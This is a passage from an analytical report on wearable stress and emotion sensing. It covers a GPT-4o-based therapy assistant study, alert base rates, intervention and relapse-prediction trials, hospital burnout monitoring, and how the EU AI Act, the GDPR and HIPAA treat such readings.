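2. A neural network classifies each window, for example as high or low arousal, and a database stores the result with the time.
3. The user types a message, such as "I lost my friend and I am not feeling good."
4. A coordinating program collects a summary of the user's diagnoses and medication, passages from a textbook on cognitive behavioural therapy, and a summary of recent emotion records.
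5. The program combines all this with the message, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes the reply.

To find the textbook passages, the software turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It picks the ten passages closest in meaning to the user's message, drops weak matches and passes at most two to the language model. Al Ghoul uses this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, to make the model less likely to invent advice.

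GPT-4o receives a statement about the user, for instance that stress was high on most days last week, rather than the pulse data, and the statement doesn't include how uncertain the classification was. When Al Ghoul tested 12 networks on new people, using recordings of 28 participants in virtual reality, the best network had an average F1 score of 0.59 for arousal and 0.63 for valence, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A week of such classifications could easily misdescribe how someone felt, and GPT-4o would then base its sympathetic response on the wrong description.

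### What the Ottawa study tested

Twenty-four volunteers each played one of three fictional people: a student before exams, someone grieving for a friend, or someone with borderline personality disorder. They chatted with four versions of the system in turn and rated each from 1 to 5. Five mental health professionals then rated the transcripts from three of the volunteers. Each version in the table adds something to the one on its left.

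| Average rating | Plain GPT-4o | With instructions to act as a therapist | With the textbook | With user history and emotion records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers: like a therapy conversation | 1.25 | 3.38 | 3.92 | 4.50 |
| Volunteers: empathy | 1.63 | 3.38 | 4.04 | 4.58 |
| Volunteers: personalisation | 1.75 | 3.38 | 4.00 | 4.58 |
| Professionals: all five criteria | 2.68 | 3.82 | 3.66 | 4.02 |
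| Professionals: close to a real therapist | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

Most of the improvement came from telling GPT-4o to behave like a therapist, which needs no sensor. The last step also reliably raised the volunteers' ratings, but it added the user's history and the emotion records together, so it is unclear from this study whether the emotion records helped at all.

Al Ghoul also wrote the emotion records to fit each character. The grieving character, for example, had a month of mostly negative states. The records therefore matched the characters' emotions by design, so the study at best shows what a perfect emotion sensor might add. It had no real-time emotional data, although Al Ghoul says in the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* that the results confirmed that "integrating real-time emotional context makes a real difference".

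The order of the chats may have favoured the full system too. Plain GPT-4o came third in all three orders that Al Ghoul used, and the full system came last for 16 of the 24 volunteers, although Al Ghoul describes the exposure as balanced. The volunteers also had to enter a username for the full system, so they could tell it was the personalised one.

The professionals were less impressed by the additions. Two of the five rated the full system above the version with only the therapist instructions, two rated it below, and one rated them equally. The thesis concludes that professionals and volunteers ranked the versions in the same order, but the professionals put the textbook version third and the volunteers put it second.

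The study did not measure clinical outcomes or whether the volunteers felt better afterwards. None of them reported having a mental health condition at the time. Al Ghoul acknowledges that the findings concern perceived quality in simulated situations. The University of Ottawa lists live interventions triggered by a smartwatch as future work.

### How many alerts would be right?

An unprompted system has to decide when to interrupt, and even an accurate detector will interrupt wrongly if stress is uncommon. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a detector flags 92 per cent of stressed hours (its sensitivity) and leaves 92 per cent of the other hours unflagged (its specificity). If the wearer is stressed in 5 per cent of hours, then 50 hours in every 1,000 are stressed and 950 are not:

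correct alerts = 0.92 × 50 = 46

false alerts = 0.08 × 950 = 76

share of alerts that are right = 46 / (46 + 76) = 38 per cent

The next table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to a waking day of 16 hours.

| Checks | Share of checks that find the wearer stressed | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 20% | 2.9 | 1.0 | 74% |
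| Every hour | 5% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 38% |
| Every hour | 1% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 10% |
| Every five minutes | 5% | 8.8 | 14.6 | 38% |
| Every five minutes | 0.8% | 1.5 | 15.2 | 9% |

If stress is equally common in the shorter windows, checking more often increases correct and false alerts in the same proportion, so 38 per cent of alerts are still correct. Stress is usually less common in them, because few stressful hours are stressful throughout. The last row assumes that stress fills only ten minutes of each stressful hour. In practice, false alerts would cluster, since one lively conversation could set off several in a row, and a device could merge these into one.

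The 92 per cent is also optimistic. The pulse model by Saha and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.59 for stress reports in daily life. If its scores follow bell curves, the model would flag about 37 per cent of the other hours when set to catch half of the stressed ones. With stress in 5 per cent of hours, only about 7 per cent of its alerts would be right, compared with 5 per cent for alerts sent at random.

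How much a false alert matters depends on what the alert does. An unnecessary suggestion to breathe slowly wastes a minute, but a false message to a therapist or a parent could cause real alarm.

One way around the problem is to define stress relative to the person. Bögemann, Krause and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triggering just-in-time adaptive interventions*, which enrolled 215 students at five sites in Europe and Israel. During a week without exams, each student answered up to ten short questionnaires a day and wore a wristband that measured pulse, skin conductance and movement. The researchers combined the answers and signals into a stress score, and set each student's threshold so that 40 per cent of the moments in that week counted as stressful. In three later weeks, scores above the threshold triggered an exercise, such as finding a more positive but realistic view of a problem.

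Even a student with a calm life then gets regular practice. But an alert means only that the moment was among that student's more stressful ones, which may not be very stressful. The monitoring is also not purely passive, because Bögemann and colleagues consider physiology alone insufficient and rely on the questionnaires to tell stress from excitement. Students answered only 43 per cent of the questionnaires. The system triggered an average of 1.6 exercises a day, which shows that the technology works, but the researchers left the question of whether the exercises help for a later paper.

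### Distress that triggers no alert

A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but misses more distress. Suppose it raises the specificity of the detector in the example to 99 per cent and lowers its sensitivity to 60 per cent. Of the 1,000 hours, the detector now flags 30 stressed and about 10 unstressed ones, so three quarters of its alerts are right. But it misses 20 of the 50 stressed hours, instead of four.

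A system that relies on signs of bodily activation would miss some people much more often than others. It is likely to miss someone who is quietly despairing, since sadness need not involve a fast pulse or sweaty palms. Medication that slows the heart can hide panic. If users come to expect the device to detect when something is wrong, they may take the lack of a message as a sign that they are fine, or wait for one that never comes.

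For this reason, a system needs to let people ask for help themselves. The students in Bögemann and colleagues' study could start an exercise whenever they wanted. Al Ghoul writes that a real deployment of UbiMyTherapist would need formal ways to detect risk, and some of the professionals who rated it said they would hesitate to recommend such a tool to higher-risk clients.

### Does sensing the right moment help?

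A just-in-time adaptive intervention delivers support when a system judges it most useful. Testing one requires comparing prompts with no prompts, to see whether prompting helps, and sensor-timed prompts with prompts at other times, to see whether the sensor works better than a simple timer.

*Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, 2025) tested the timing of prompts in two experiments with mostly young, healthy students. Participants wore a sensor that recorded their heartbeats and movement. On the first day, the software estimated how much each person's HRV, measured as RMSSD, fell when they moved. For the next three days, it sent a prompt whenever RMSSD had been clearly lower than movement would explain in 13 of the past 28 minutes. It also sent prompts at random. After each prompt, participants rated their stress and brooding thoughts,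 did a one-minute exercise and rated them again.

In the first experiment, 60 people breathed slowly, at six breaths a minute. Their stress ratings fell by an average of 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and the fall was practically the same after sensor-triggered and random prompts (a difference of 0.02 points, p = 0.82). In the second, 50 people either paid attention to their breathing or focused on an object nearby. Their stress ratings fell by 0.07 points, again with no reliable advantage for sensor-triggered prompts. Sensor-triggered prompts also had no reliable advantage in reducing brooding in either experiment.

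The first result is weaker than you would expect from 60 participants, because only 20 of them ever received a sensor-triggered prompt, compared with 44 of the 50 in the second experiment. Every prompt also came with an exercise, so there were no exercise-free prompts for comparison, and the ratings might have fallen just because people answered the same questions twice within minutes.

HRV did rise more after sensor-triggered prompts. This was partly to be expected, because these prompts came when HRV was unusually low and had more room to recover. Schwerdtfeger looked for moments when HRV had been just as low but the app had sent no prompt, and found a smaller recovery there. But the app sent no prompts for an hour after each trigger, so some of these moments probably came soon after an earlier exercise. Randomly sending or withholding prompts when HRV was low would have allowed a fairer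 comparison.

Sense2Stop, a completed Northwestern University trial with smokers trying to quit, was micro-randomised, meaning that it randomised moments instead of people. Whenever a participant was available, the trial randomly determined whether their phone would vibrate and open a relaxation app. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sense2Stop*, the researchers wanted to recognise stress and offer relaxation exercises in the moment to reduce the likelihood of stress, smoking and overeating soon afterwards. The trial directory Syfrah lists the main outcome as the probability of being stressed in the following two hours. This design can separate the effect of a prompt from the natural end of a stressful spell. However, if the same sensors also measure the outcome, slow breathing could improve the measured result without making anyone feel better.

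*Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* describes another trial, which compares people rather than moments. The researchers enrolled 213 people to test well-timed exercises against general advice on stress. They had not begun their analysis when they published the plan.

More use of an app does not guarantee more benefit. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a four-week workplace study in which people completed more exercises when sensors triggered them than when they came on a schedule, but their stress did not fall significantly more. It also cites a small study that linked stress alerts from wearables to a chatbot, in which only a fraction of the alerts warranted any intervention. Language models make such support easier to build, but research on combining them with alerts is at an early stage. For example, *Exploring Expert Perspectives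 on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) presents a working system called EmBot and reports interviews with experts about its design, but does not test whether it helps.

Short exercises may well make people feel slightly better, but these trials so far provide little evidence that using sensors to decide when to offer them adds to that benefit.

### Sleep, activity and the return of illness

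Wearables may be better suited to detecting slower changes. A depressive or manic episode develops over days or weeks, so a device can collect many readings before it has to act. Averaging those readings reduces random variation. If someone's sleep varies randomly by 1.5 hours from night to night, the average of seven nights varies by only about 1.5 / √7, or 0.6 hours. In the Dutch student study, the watch's readings also matched the wearers' own reports far better for sleep than for momentary stress.

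Shimgekar and colleagues built a chatbot around such day-level data. It compares a person's sleep, activity, heart rate and other Oura ring readings with their earlier average, describes the changes in words, and uses them when it recommends a coping exercise. Sixty adults used either this chatbot or one that remembered only past conversations. After four weeks, perceived stress had fallen by 14.2 per cent with the ring and 3.6 per cent without it, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Participants had also responded to different flyers, one of which offered the chance to try a smart ring, so the groups may have differed from the start.

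Bipolar disorder is the most natural test for predicting illness because it comes in episodes, and altered sleep and activity are among its main symptoms. According to *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* (Ebner-Priemer, Deserno and Reichert, 2026), observational studies have claimed to predict new episodes with over 95 per cent accuracy, but every randomised trial that used phone or wearable data to predict and prevent them has failed.

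This gap exists partly because new episodes are rare. Suppose one begins in 2 per cent of weeks. A model that never gives a warning would then be 98 per cent accurate. Over 1,000 patient-weeks, a model with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity would catch 19 of the 20 episodes but raise 49 false alarms, so only 28 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

Many studies also recorded too few episodes to learn from. The most common study length was 12 weeks. Even in two landmark trials lasting six and nine months, each patient had less than a 20 per cent chance of a new episode. Ebner-Priemer and colleagues recommend studies long enough for at least half of the patients to relapse, which in their experience takes more than a year.

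Searching through many features creates false discoveries. Some studies extract 6,552 features from recordings of a patient's voice. Even if none of them were related to relapse, about 330 would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance.

Some models also use information from the future. A common method compares each day with the patient's average for the whole study. Suppose a patient sleeps seven hours a night for six healthy months, then five hours a night for the next six. The average for the year is six, so the healthy nights all look an hour too long and the later ones an hour too short, which separates them perfectly. A watch in the third month would have recorded only seven-hour nights, so it could not calculate that average. Normalising a laboratory recording with data from a later stress test causes the same kind of leakage.

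Among the depression studies, Ebner-Priemer and colleagues consider RADAR-MDD the most impressive. It followed 600 people for a year but measured the severity of their symptoms only every three months. If someone was well in March and depressed in June, the data did not show in which week the episode began, so a model could not be trained to recognize the changes that came before it. Newer studies run longer and collect answers more often. In one of them, GEMCO, participants answer a single question a day for two years, and they get more questions, or even an interview, when their answers suggest that an episode may be starting.

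Sleep and activity may still contain warning signs despite these failures, since most of the studies had little chance of finding them. But no randomised trial has yet shown that acting on such signs prevents an episode of bipolar disorder.

Keeping people involved is also difficult. Across 70 randomised trials of smartphone interventions, only 34 per cent of users completed the whole programme. Human contact seems to help. Ebner-Priemer and colleagues cite the SELFIE trial, in which an app combined with three face-to-face sessions considerably improved the self-esteem of young people who had experienced childhood adversity.

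### What a reading does to the person who sees it

A reading can change the feeling it is supposed to measure. In *Cognitive Effects of False Heart-Rate Feedback* (1966), Stuart Valins showed men photographs of women and played them sounds that they took for their own heartbeat. The men found a photograph more attractive if the false heartbeat had changed while they were looking at it. Costa, Adams and colleagues (2016) used the same effect to calm people in *EmotionCheck*. In their experiment with 67 participants, false feedback from a wrist device that vibrated like a slow heartbeat kept anxiety lower than in the comparison groups.

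If a false sign of calm can reduce anxiety, a false sign of stress might well increase it, although neither experiment tested a stress score. If a watch misclassified excitement as stress, the wearer could feel worse after seeing the score, which would then seem accurate.

Evidence on whether tracking causes worry comes mostly from heart patients. *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Rosman, Lampert and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Wearable users were more preoccupied with their symptoms than non-users, and about one in five users felt anxious when the device reported an irregular rhythm. Anxious people may be more likely to buy such a device, so the survey cannot show that wearables caused the preoccupation.

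Readings can also prompt useful reflection. In the study by Shimgekar and colleagues, 69 per cent of people whose chatbot used ring data said they had come to reflect differently on their stress, compared with 46 per cent of the others, though this difference was not significant either. Some of the professionals who assessed UbiMyTherapist thought that a record of bodily changes between sessions could help clients recognise what upsets them. Others feared that clients would find constant measurement dehumanising, or that noisy signals would distract from what they wanted to talk about.

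Shimgekar and colleagues instructed their chatbot to give priority to the person's own account when it disagrees with the device. A system without such a rule might tell someone who feels fine that she has had a stressful week, and she may believe it because a sensor's number seems more objective than a feeling.

### Wellness product or medical device?

In the United States, what a maker claims about a product largely determines whether anyone checks such effects before it goes on sale. Federal law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Since 2016 the law has exempted software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease.

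The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar policy to low-risk hardware such as watches. Its guidance *General Wellness*, revised in January 2026, counts relaxation and stress management as wellness uses, but not claims to treat an anxiety disorder. The same breathing exercise, triggered by the same sensor, can therefore be a wellness feature if a company sells it for "managing stress" and a medical device if the company sells it for panic disorder.

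A watch that predicted relapse in bipolar disorder would clearly be a medical device. UbiMyTherapist is harder to classify. Al Ghoul describes it as well-being support that complements therapy, but the design stores diagnoses and medication, draws on a therapy textbook, and adapts its replies to conditions such as depression. A company selling it in the United States to people with those conditions would probably have to treat it as a medical device and show the FDA that it was safe and effective. If a company sells a stress score with breathing prompts as a wellness feature, it does not have to show the FDA that the score matches how people feel or that the prompts help.

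## Emotion monitoring at work and the European ban

A stress-tracking watch is harder to stop wearing when an employer supplied it and the manager who can see the readings also decides the wearer's shifts and promotion. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union (EU) has banned most uses of artificial intelligence (AI) to infer emotions at work and in education. The ban covers general stress monitoring and attempts to detect burnout, even when the employer intends to help employees.

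### Hospitals that gave their staff watches

Hospital staff have often worn stress monitors at work, mostly as research volunteers. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* reports on 52 nurses at a Taiwanese hospital who gave written consent and wore the Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 90 days in 2022. Their readings went through their phones to Garmin's servers and then to the researchers' database. A head nurse entered each nurse's work details through a web page. With consent, the researchers also got the nurses' salaries, marital status and whether they had children from hospital records. They stored the readings under random identifiers and kept names separately.

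The researchers do not report using the stress scores to manage individual nurses. But they linked the scores with shifts and personnel records, so a hospital could turn a similar system into a management tool with little technical work.

A manager could easily misread such data. Night-shift nurses scored about 12 points lower than day-shift nurses, and nurses who changed shifts at least twice a month scored about 15 points lower than nurses on a fixed schedule. Only seven nurses worked nights, so the first estimate is uncertain. The scores may also reflect when the nurses slept or wore the watch. The researchers nevertheless suggest that support might focus on younger nurses and those on fixed day shifts, but they want the findings checked against questionnaires before anyone acts on them.

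*Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data* (Ayres, Quaye and colleagues, 2026) describes how Children's Mercy, an American hospital system in Kansas City, tried to identify burnout among its own clinicians. It gave 62 doctors and nurse practitioners a Garmin watch for three months, and they filled in a burnout questionnaire every six weeks. Among the 41 with enough data, a model identified 91 per cent of those at higher risk and correctly classified 89 per cent of the others. The researchers hope such models will help organisations respond to burnout.

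Those figures are probably too high. The researchers calculated 756 features per person and kept 122 that differed between the two groups at a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. About 76 features would meet that threshold by chance alone. The researchers also appear to have chosen the features using all 41 people before splitting the data for testing, which is a form of leakage.

The model's predictions may also have reflected where people worked. All 17 hospital-ward clinicians were in the higher-risk group, and all nine lower-risk clinicians worked in urgent care. Flagging everyone on the wards would catch 17 of the 32 higher-risk clinicians with no false alarms. One of the model's most important features was based on how far people walked, which could easily differ between a ward and an urgent care clinic.

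In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken privacy law by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers from their voices, according to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. Its main concern, that employees are in a subordinate position, applies equally to emotion monitoring with a watch that measures pulse.

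### What the law counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a workplace system only if it meets every condition in Article 5(1)(f). The conditions amount to five questions:

1. Does someone sell the AI system, put it into service or use it?
2. Does it work from biometric data?
3. Does it infer emotions?
4. Does this happen in a workplace or an educational institution?
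5. Is the system intended for something other than medical or safety reasons?

The ban applies if the answer to all five questions is yes. Consent is not among the conditions, so an employee's agreement does not make a banned system legal. The Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. This exemption could cover studies like the two hospital projects, but not later use of the systems by management.

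The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists heartbeats and electrocardiograms as examples in its 2025 guidelines on the ban. Under the narrower definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the data must also allow or confirm a person's unique identification, but a watch can estimate stress from the pulse without identifying anyone.

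The choice of definition could determine whether the ban covers most watches. The European Commission applies the broad definition. FPF objects that recital 14 of the Act's explanatory preamble calls for reading "biometric data" in the light of the GDPR. Under the narrow definition, many emotion recognition systems would escape the ban. The Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that its guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

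The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. The preamble lists emotions such as happiness, anger, shame and excitement, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Stress appears in neither list, but the European Commission treats it as covered in practice, since the Commission rules out general stress monitoring at work and counts detecting "emotional arousal" during an exam as emotion recognition.

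The legal definition depends on a system's purpose rather than its accuracy. If a company sells a score to employers as a way to find out which employees feel stressed, the score can fall under the ban even if it hardly reflects how they feel. A watchmaker could reply that its score measures bodily activation, a physical state. The evidence from the Garmin studies supports that description, but it doesn't change the purpose for which the score is sold. Lawmakers cited doubts about the science as one reason for the ban.

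### Fatigue, burnout and a watch from the employer

The next table gives the European Commission's reading of some difficult cases.

| Use | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning a pilot or driver of fatigue | Outside the ban | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Detecting burnout or depression in staff | Banned | Not covered by the medical exception |
| Measuring employees' general well-being | Banned | Not a medical use |
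| Measuring stress in someone who works with dangerous machines | May be legal | Stress could create a specific danger |
| Helping an autistic employee with emotion recognition | Legal | Medical reason |
| Following students' eyes during an online exam | Outside the ban | Becomes illegal if the software also infers anxiety |
| A language app that recognises emotions | Depends on who requires it | Legal for private study, illegal if a school makes students use it |

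The law separates fatigue from emotion, but they are harder to tell apart in the body. Software could use the same heart rate and HRV data to produce a "fatigue" score in one product and a "stress" score in another. The European Commission warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", and the same reasoning should apply to a stress score renamed "fatigue". FPF notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish emotion from mood, so it is unclear whether the ban covers software that estimates someone's mood over several days.

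The burnout questionnaire used at Children's Mercy measures emotional exhaustion, a cynical attitude to patients and a reduced sense of achievement. A model that predicts those answers is therefore predicting how people feel about their work, not just how tired they are.

The medical exception is narrow because the European Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that the product meets EU requirements. A consumer watch sold for wellness does not qualify. It is less clear whether the exception would cover an occupational doctor using a certified device to diagnose depression, because the Commission accepts certified devices for therapy but rejects systems for detecting depression at work.

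The European Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if human resources staff cannot see the results and the results do not affect the working relationship. Its guidelines do not cover an employer that gives staff a wellness watch and sees none of the data, but that arrangement resembles the training case. If the employer requires staff to wear the watch or receives their scores, the arrangement looks much more like the well-being monitoring that the Commission considers illegal.

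Hospitals can still monitor their patients, even though a hospital is also a workplace. The Northwestern patch, for instance, could monitor a sick baby without breaking the ban. If a system aimed at patients might also pick up the emotions of staff, the hospital has to take precautions against screening staff.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It left the ban on inferring emotions and the relevant definitions alone, but delayed the duties for emotion recognition systems that remain legal. These dates now apply:

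| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating |
| 2 December 2027 | Further duties for legal emotion recognition systems, previously due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Act classes the emotion recognition systems it permits as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, document how the system works, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. According to heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, draft guidelines from May 2026 treat smartwatch systems as high-risk if they detect feelings from data such as heart rate.

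Makers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the usefulness of that figure depends on how the system was tested. A buyer would learn little about accuracy on an ordinary working day from a laboratory figure such as WESAD's 93 per cent.

The delay may also have lasting effects. Unless it is intended for public authorities, a system on the market before 2 December 2027 will have to meet these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore release an emotion feature before that date and sell it for years without complying, as long as its design stays largely the same.

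An organisation that uses an emotion-monitoring system is already required to tell everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure. The European Commission (2026) does not prescribe a method, so a sign, a pop-up message or a spoken notice may be enough. The AI Act does not require the organisation to explain why it uses the system, but data protection law does. Telling people about a system does not make it legal, so an employer cannot avoid the ban this way.

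National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these transparency rules, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, a note by the law firm DLA Piper, says the EU's AI Office has set up tools for individuals to report suspected breaches.

### Health data and an employee's consent

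The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act, even to systems that the AI Act allows. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing health data unless an exception applies. A pulse recording linked to a named employee and used to estimate stress or burnout is very likely to be health data, because it supports a conclusion about the employee's physical or mental health.

Explicit consent is one exception, but it counts only if the person gives it freely and can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. Suppose a head nurse invites her team of 20 to wear stress watches, and 18 agree. Nobody threatens the other two, but the head nurse can see who refused, and she writes the rota and the annual reviews. A nurse might well agree just to avoid looking uncooperative.

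In *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, published in 2017, shortly before the GDPR took effect, European data protection authorities addressed devices that collect employees' health data. They considered valid consent highly unlikely because employees depend financially on their employer. They also considered the monitoring illegal even if an outside company collects the data and gives the employer only aggregated figures.

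Article 9 of the GDPR has other exceptions that do not depend on consent. For example, a professional bound by secrecy may process health data for occupational medicine where the law provides for it. An occupational doctor could examine an employee under this exception without passing the readings to the employee's manager, but the AI Act's ban would still apply to any emotion recognition.

An employer could still breach data protection law even if a court decided that the readings were not health data. FPF notes that in the Budapest Bank case, the authority treated the voice recordings as ordinary personal data and still found several breaches. The authority required a separate weighing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position.

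### A hospital that shows managers team averages

Suppose a hospital in the EU offers its nurses free watches that estimate stress. Wearing one is voluntary, each nurse sees her own score, and managers see only a weekly average for each team. The hospital wants to find overworked teams and send them extra staff.

The watch probably contains an AI system if it uses a trained network, as Firstbeat's method does. The pulse data is biometric under the European Commission's broad definition. The hospital wants to monitor its nurses' stress at work, and the Commission would probably treat that as inferring an emotion. The medical and safety exceptions do not appear to apply, because the watch is not a certified medical device and the hospital is monitoring general stress rather than a specific danger. The plan therefore appears to be illegal under the ban, which has applied since February 2025.

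The hospital's best defence is that managers see only team averages, but this would probably fail because the watch first calculates a score for each nurse. The defence has some support, since FPF reads the Act's definition as covering individuals rather than groups. The European Commission similarly accepts crowd monitoring that measures the general noise and mood of a place without inferring any particular person's emotions.

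Averages do not reliably protect privacy either. Suppose a team of five has an average score of 40. One nurse goes on leave, and the average of the other four is 35. If their scores have not changed, the manager can work out hers:

absent nurse's score = 5 × 40 − 4 × 35 = 60

The manager also knows who was on leave. Learning about individuals is harder in larger teams, but anyone who can compare several weeks of data with the rota could still do it.

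Relying on the averages could also send help to the wrong team, because an exhausted night team could easily look calmer than a contented day team. If the Taiwanese estimates held here, a day team would score about 12 points higher than an otherwise identical night team, and another 5.5 points higher if the day nurses were also ten years younger. In the Dutch student study, the difference between the lowest and highest levels of felt stress was only about 3 points.

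The hospital has simpler options. It could count overtime and missed breaks, or let nurses answer an anonymous questionnaire about their workload. It could also help pay for watches that nurses choose themselves and connect to private accounts. This would be legally safer than a dashboard for managers, though the guidelines do not settle whether it is allowed.

### How monitoring affects the people monitored

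Monitoring can add to the stress it is meant to reduce. The European Commission cites research suggesting that continuous monitoring with wearables may increase stress at work and affect productivity. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, by Ravid and colleagues, pooled 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring was associated with slightly higher stress (a correlation of 0.11). Workers viewed monitoring more favorably when it was open and less invasive. The meta-analysis covers work monitoring in general, so the effect of emotion monitoring could be larger or smaller.

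A visible stress score gives employees a reason to try to lower it. A nurse could do this by breathing slowly, sitting down more often or leaving the watch at home on a hard day. If managers rewarded low team averages, scores could fall without any change in workload.

Employees might also avoid harmless behaviour that raises the score. A nurse might avoid a lively conversation during her break, or avoid challenging a doctor in a meeting, because her heart would speed up. This concern is plausible, but neither hospital study measured whether wearing the watch changed people's behaviour.

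Gaps in the data can mislead managers too. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* reports that the typical surgical nurse had usable readings on 93 per cent of days and the typical emergency nurse on only 60 per cent. The reason is unknown. Ayres and colleagues report that some clinicians at Children's Mercy had practical difficulties, such as skin irritation or a watch too bulky for a small wrist. A manager could mistake either problem for a lack of cooperation.

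An error matters more when it affects someone's job. Suppose a hospital applies the Children's Mercy model to 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are burnt out. If its reported accuracy held, the model would flag 91 of those 100, but also about 99 of the other 900, so more than half of the flagged employees would not be burnt out. A manager trying to protect flagged employees might withhold a demanding project or a promotion, and the employees might never learn why.

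### Dangerous jobs and the limits of the ban

The case for monitoring is strongest when one person's lapse could kill others. A crane operator may not notice that her concentration is failing, and the people below have not agreed to that risk. The European Commission accepts that an employer may measure stress or poor concentration when either creates a specific danger, for example around hazardous machines or chemicals. The monitoring must be strictly necessary and limited in how long it lasts and whom it covers, and the employer must check whether a less intrusive method would work. The employer may not use the readings to judge performance.

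Even when the danger is serious, the sensor may be inaccurate. A firefighter's heart races because of heat, effort and alertness, all of which are normal in a fire. An employer would need evidence that the reading predicts mistakes in that job and that alarms prevent more accidents than they cause by distracting people. Fatigue warnings need the same evidence but face fewer legal obstacles because the ban doesn't cover fatigue.

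Some employers could fairly object that the ban is too wide. Ayres and colleagues argue that clinicians often fail to recognise burnout until it has harmed them, and that occasional surveys delay help. A hospital in the EU could not offer its staff a burnout warning based on their pulse, even if they wanted one and managers never saw the results. If such warnings work, that is a real loss, but it is small for now because the Children's Mercy model learned to predict answers to a questionnaire, which a hospital can still give its staff directly.

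Others consider the ban too narrow. The EU's data protection authorities called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted a general ban, with exceptions for uses such as health and research, as FPF recounts. The final law protects people only as workers, students or applicants. The ban does not stop a call centre from using AI to track its customers' anger, although the centre may not track its employees' anger this way. The ban also does not cover software that infers an employee's feelings from the text of her emails, because text is not biometric data.

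FPF identifies two further gaps. The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, so its wording may not cover software that predicts from someone's face whether she is about to resign. The European Commission believes the ban does cover intentions. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a product that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription tool that estimates how speakers feel.

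EU countries may give workers stronger protection. A country could, for example, prohibit employers from using emotion recognition even for medical reasons.

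## Who can use a consumer's readings in the United States

The EU's ban protects people at work and in education, while in the United States protection depends mostly on who holds a reading. A stress score can therefore gain or lose protection when one company passes it to another. Suppose the woman from the café lives in Seattle and wears a smart ring she bought herself. At three o'clock the ring gives her a stress score of 80 and sends it to its maker's servers. She has also connected a meditation app to her account. Later, an advertiser, an insurer or a court may want the score.

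### Why HIPAA rarely covers the maker

The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health plans, most healthcare providers, and the clearinghouses that process data for them. It also applies to their "business associates", companies that handle patient information on their behalf. A company that sells smart rings to the public is none of these, so HIPAA protects a customer's pulse readings in her cardiologist's files but not the same readings on the ring maker's servers.

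The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA. Its *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016) works through six cases, in which HIPAA's reach depends on whom the developer is working for. HIPAA binds a developer that a doctor hires to monitor patients, but not one whose app the doctor only recommends, even if the patient uses the app to send the doctor a report. A developer can be bound by HIPAA for the version of an app that a health plan offers its members but not for the version the developer sells to everyone else, as long as it keeps the two sets of data apart. A consumer could therefore get HIPAA protection for readings from a ring provided by her health plan, but not for readings from an identical ring bought in a shop.

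A new HIPAA rule will make it easier for patients to move their records outside the law's protection. As Pennic (2026) explains in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, providers and health plans will have to answer requests for records within 15 days instead of 30, and transfers to a patient's chosen app will be free. Providers and plans have until about July 2027 to comply. If a patient sends her cardiologist's records to her smart ring's app, HIPAA does not protect the copy held there.

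### What Washington requires of the maker and the app

The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to fill this gap. The act covers personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health status. It lists vital signs and bodily functions as examples, which clearly include the pulse.

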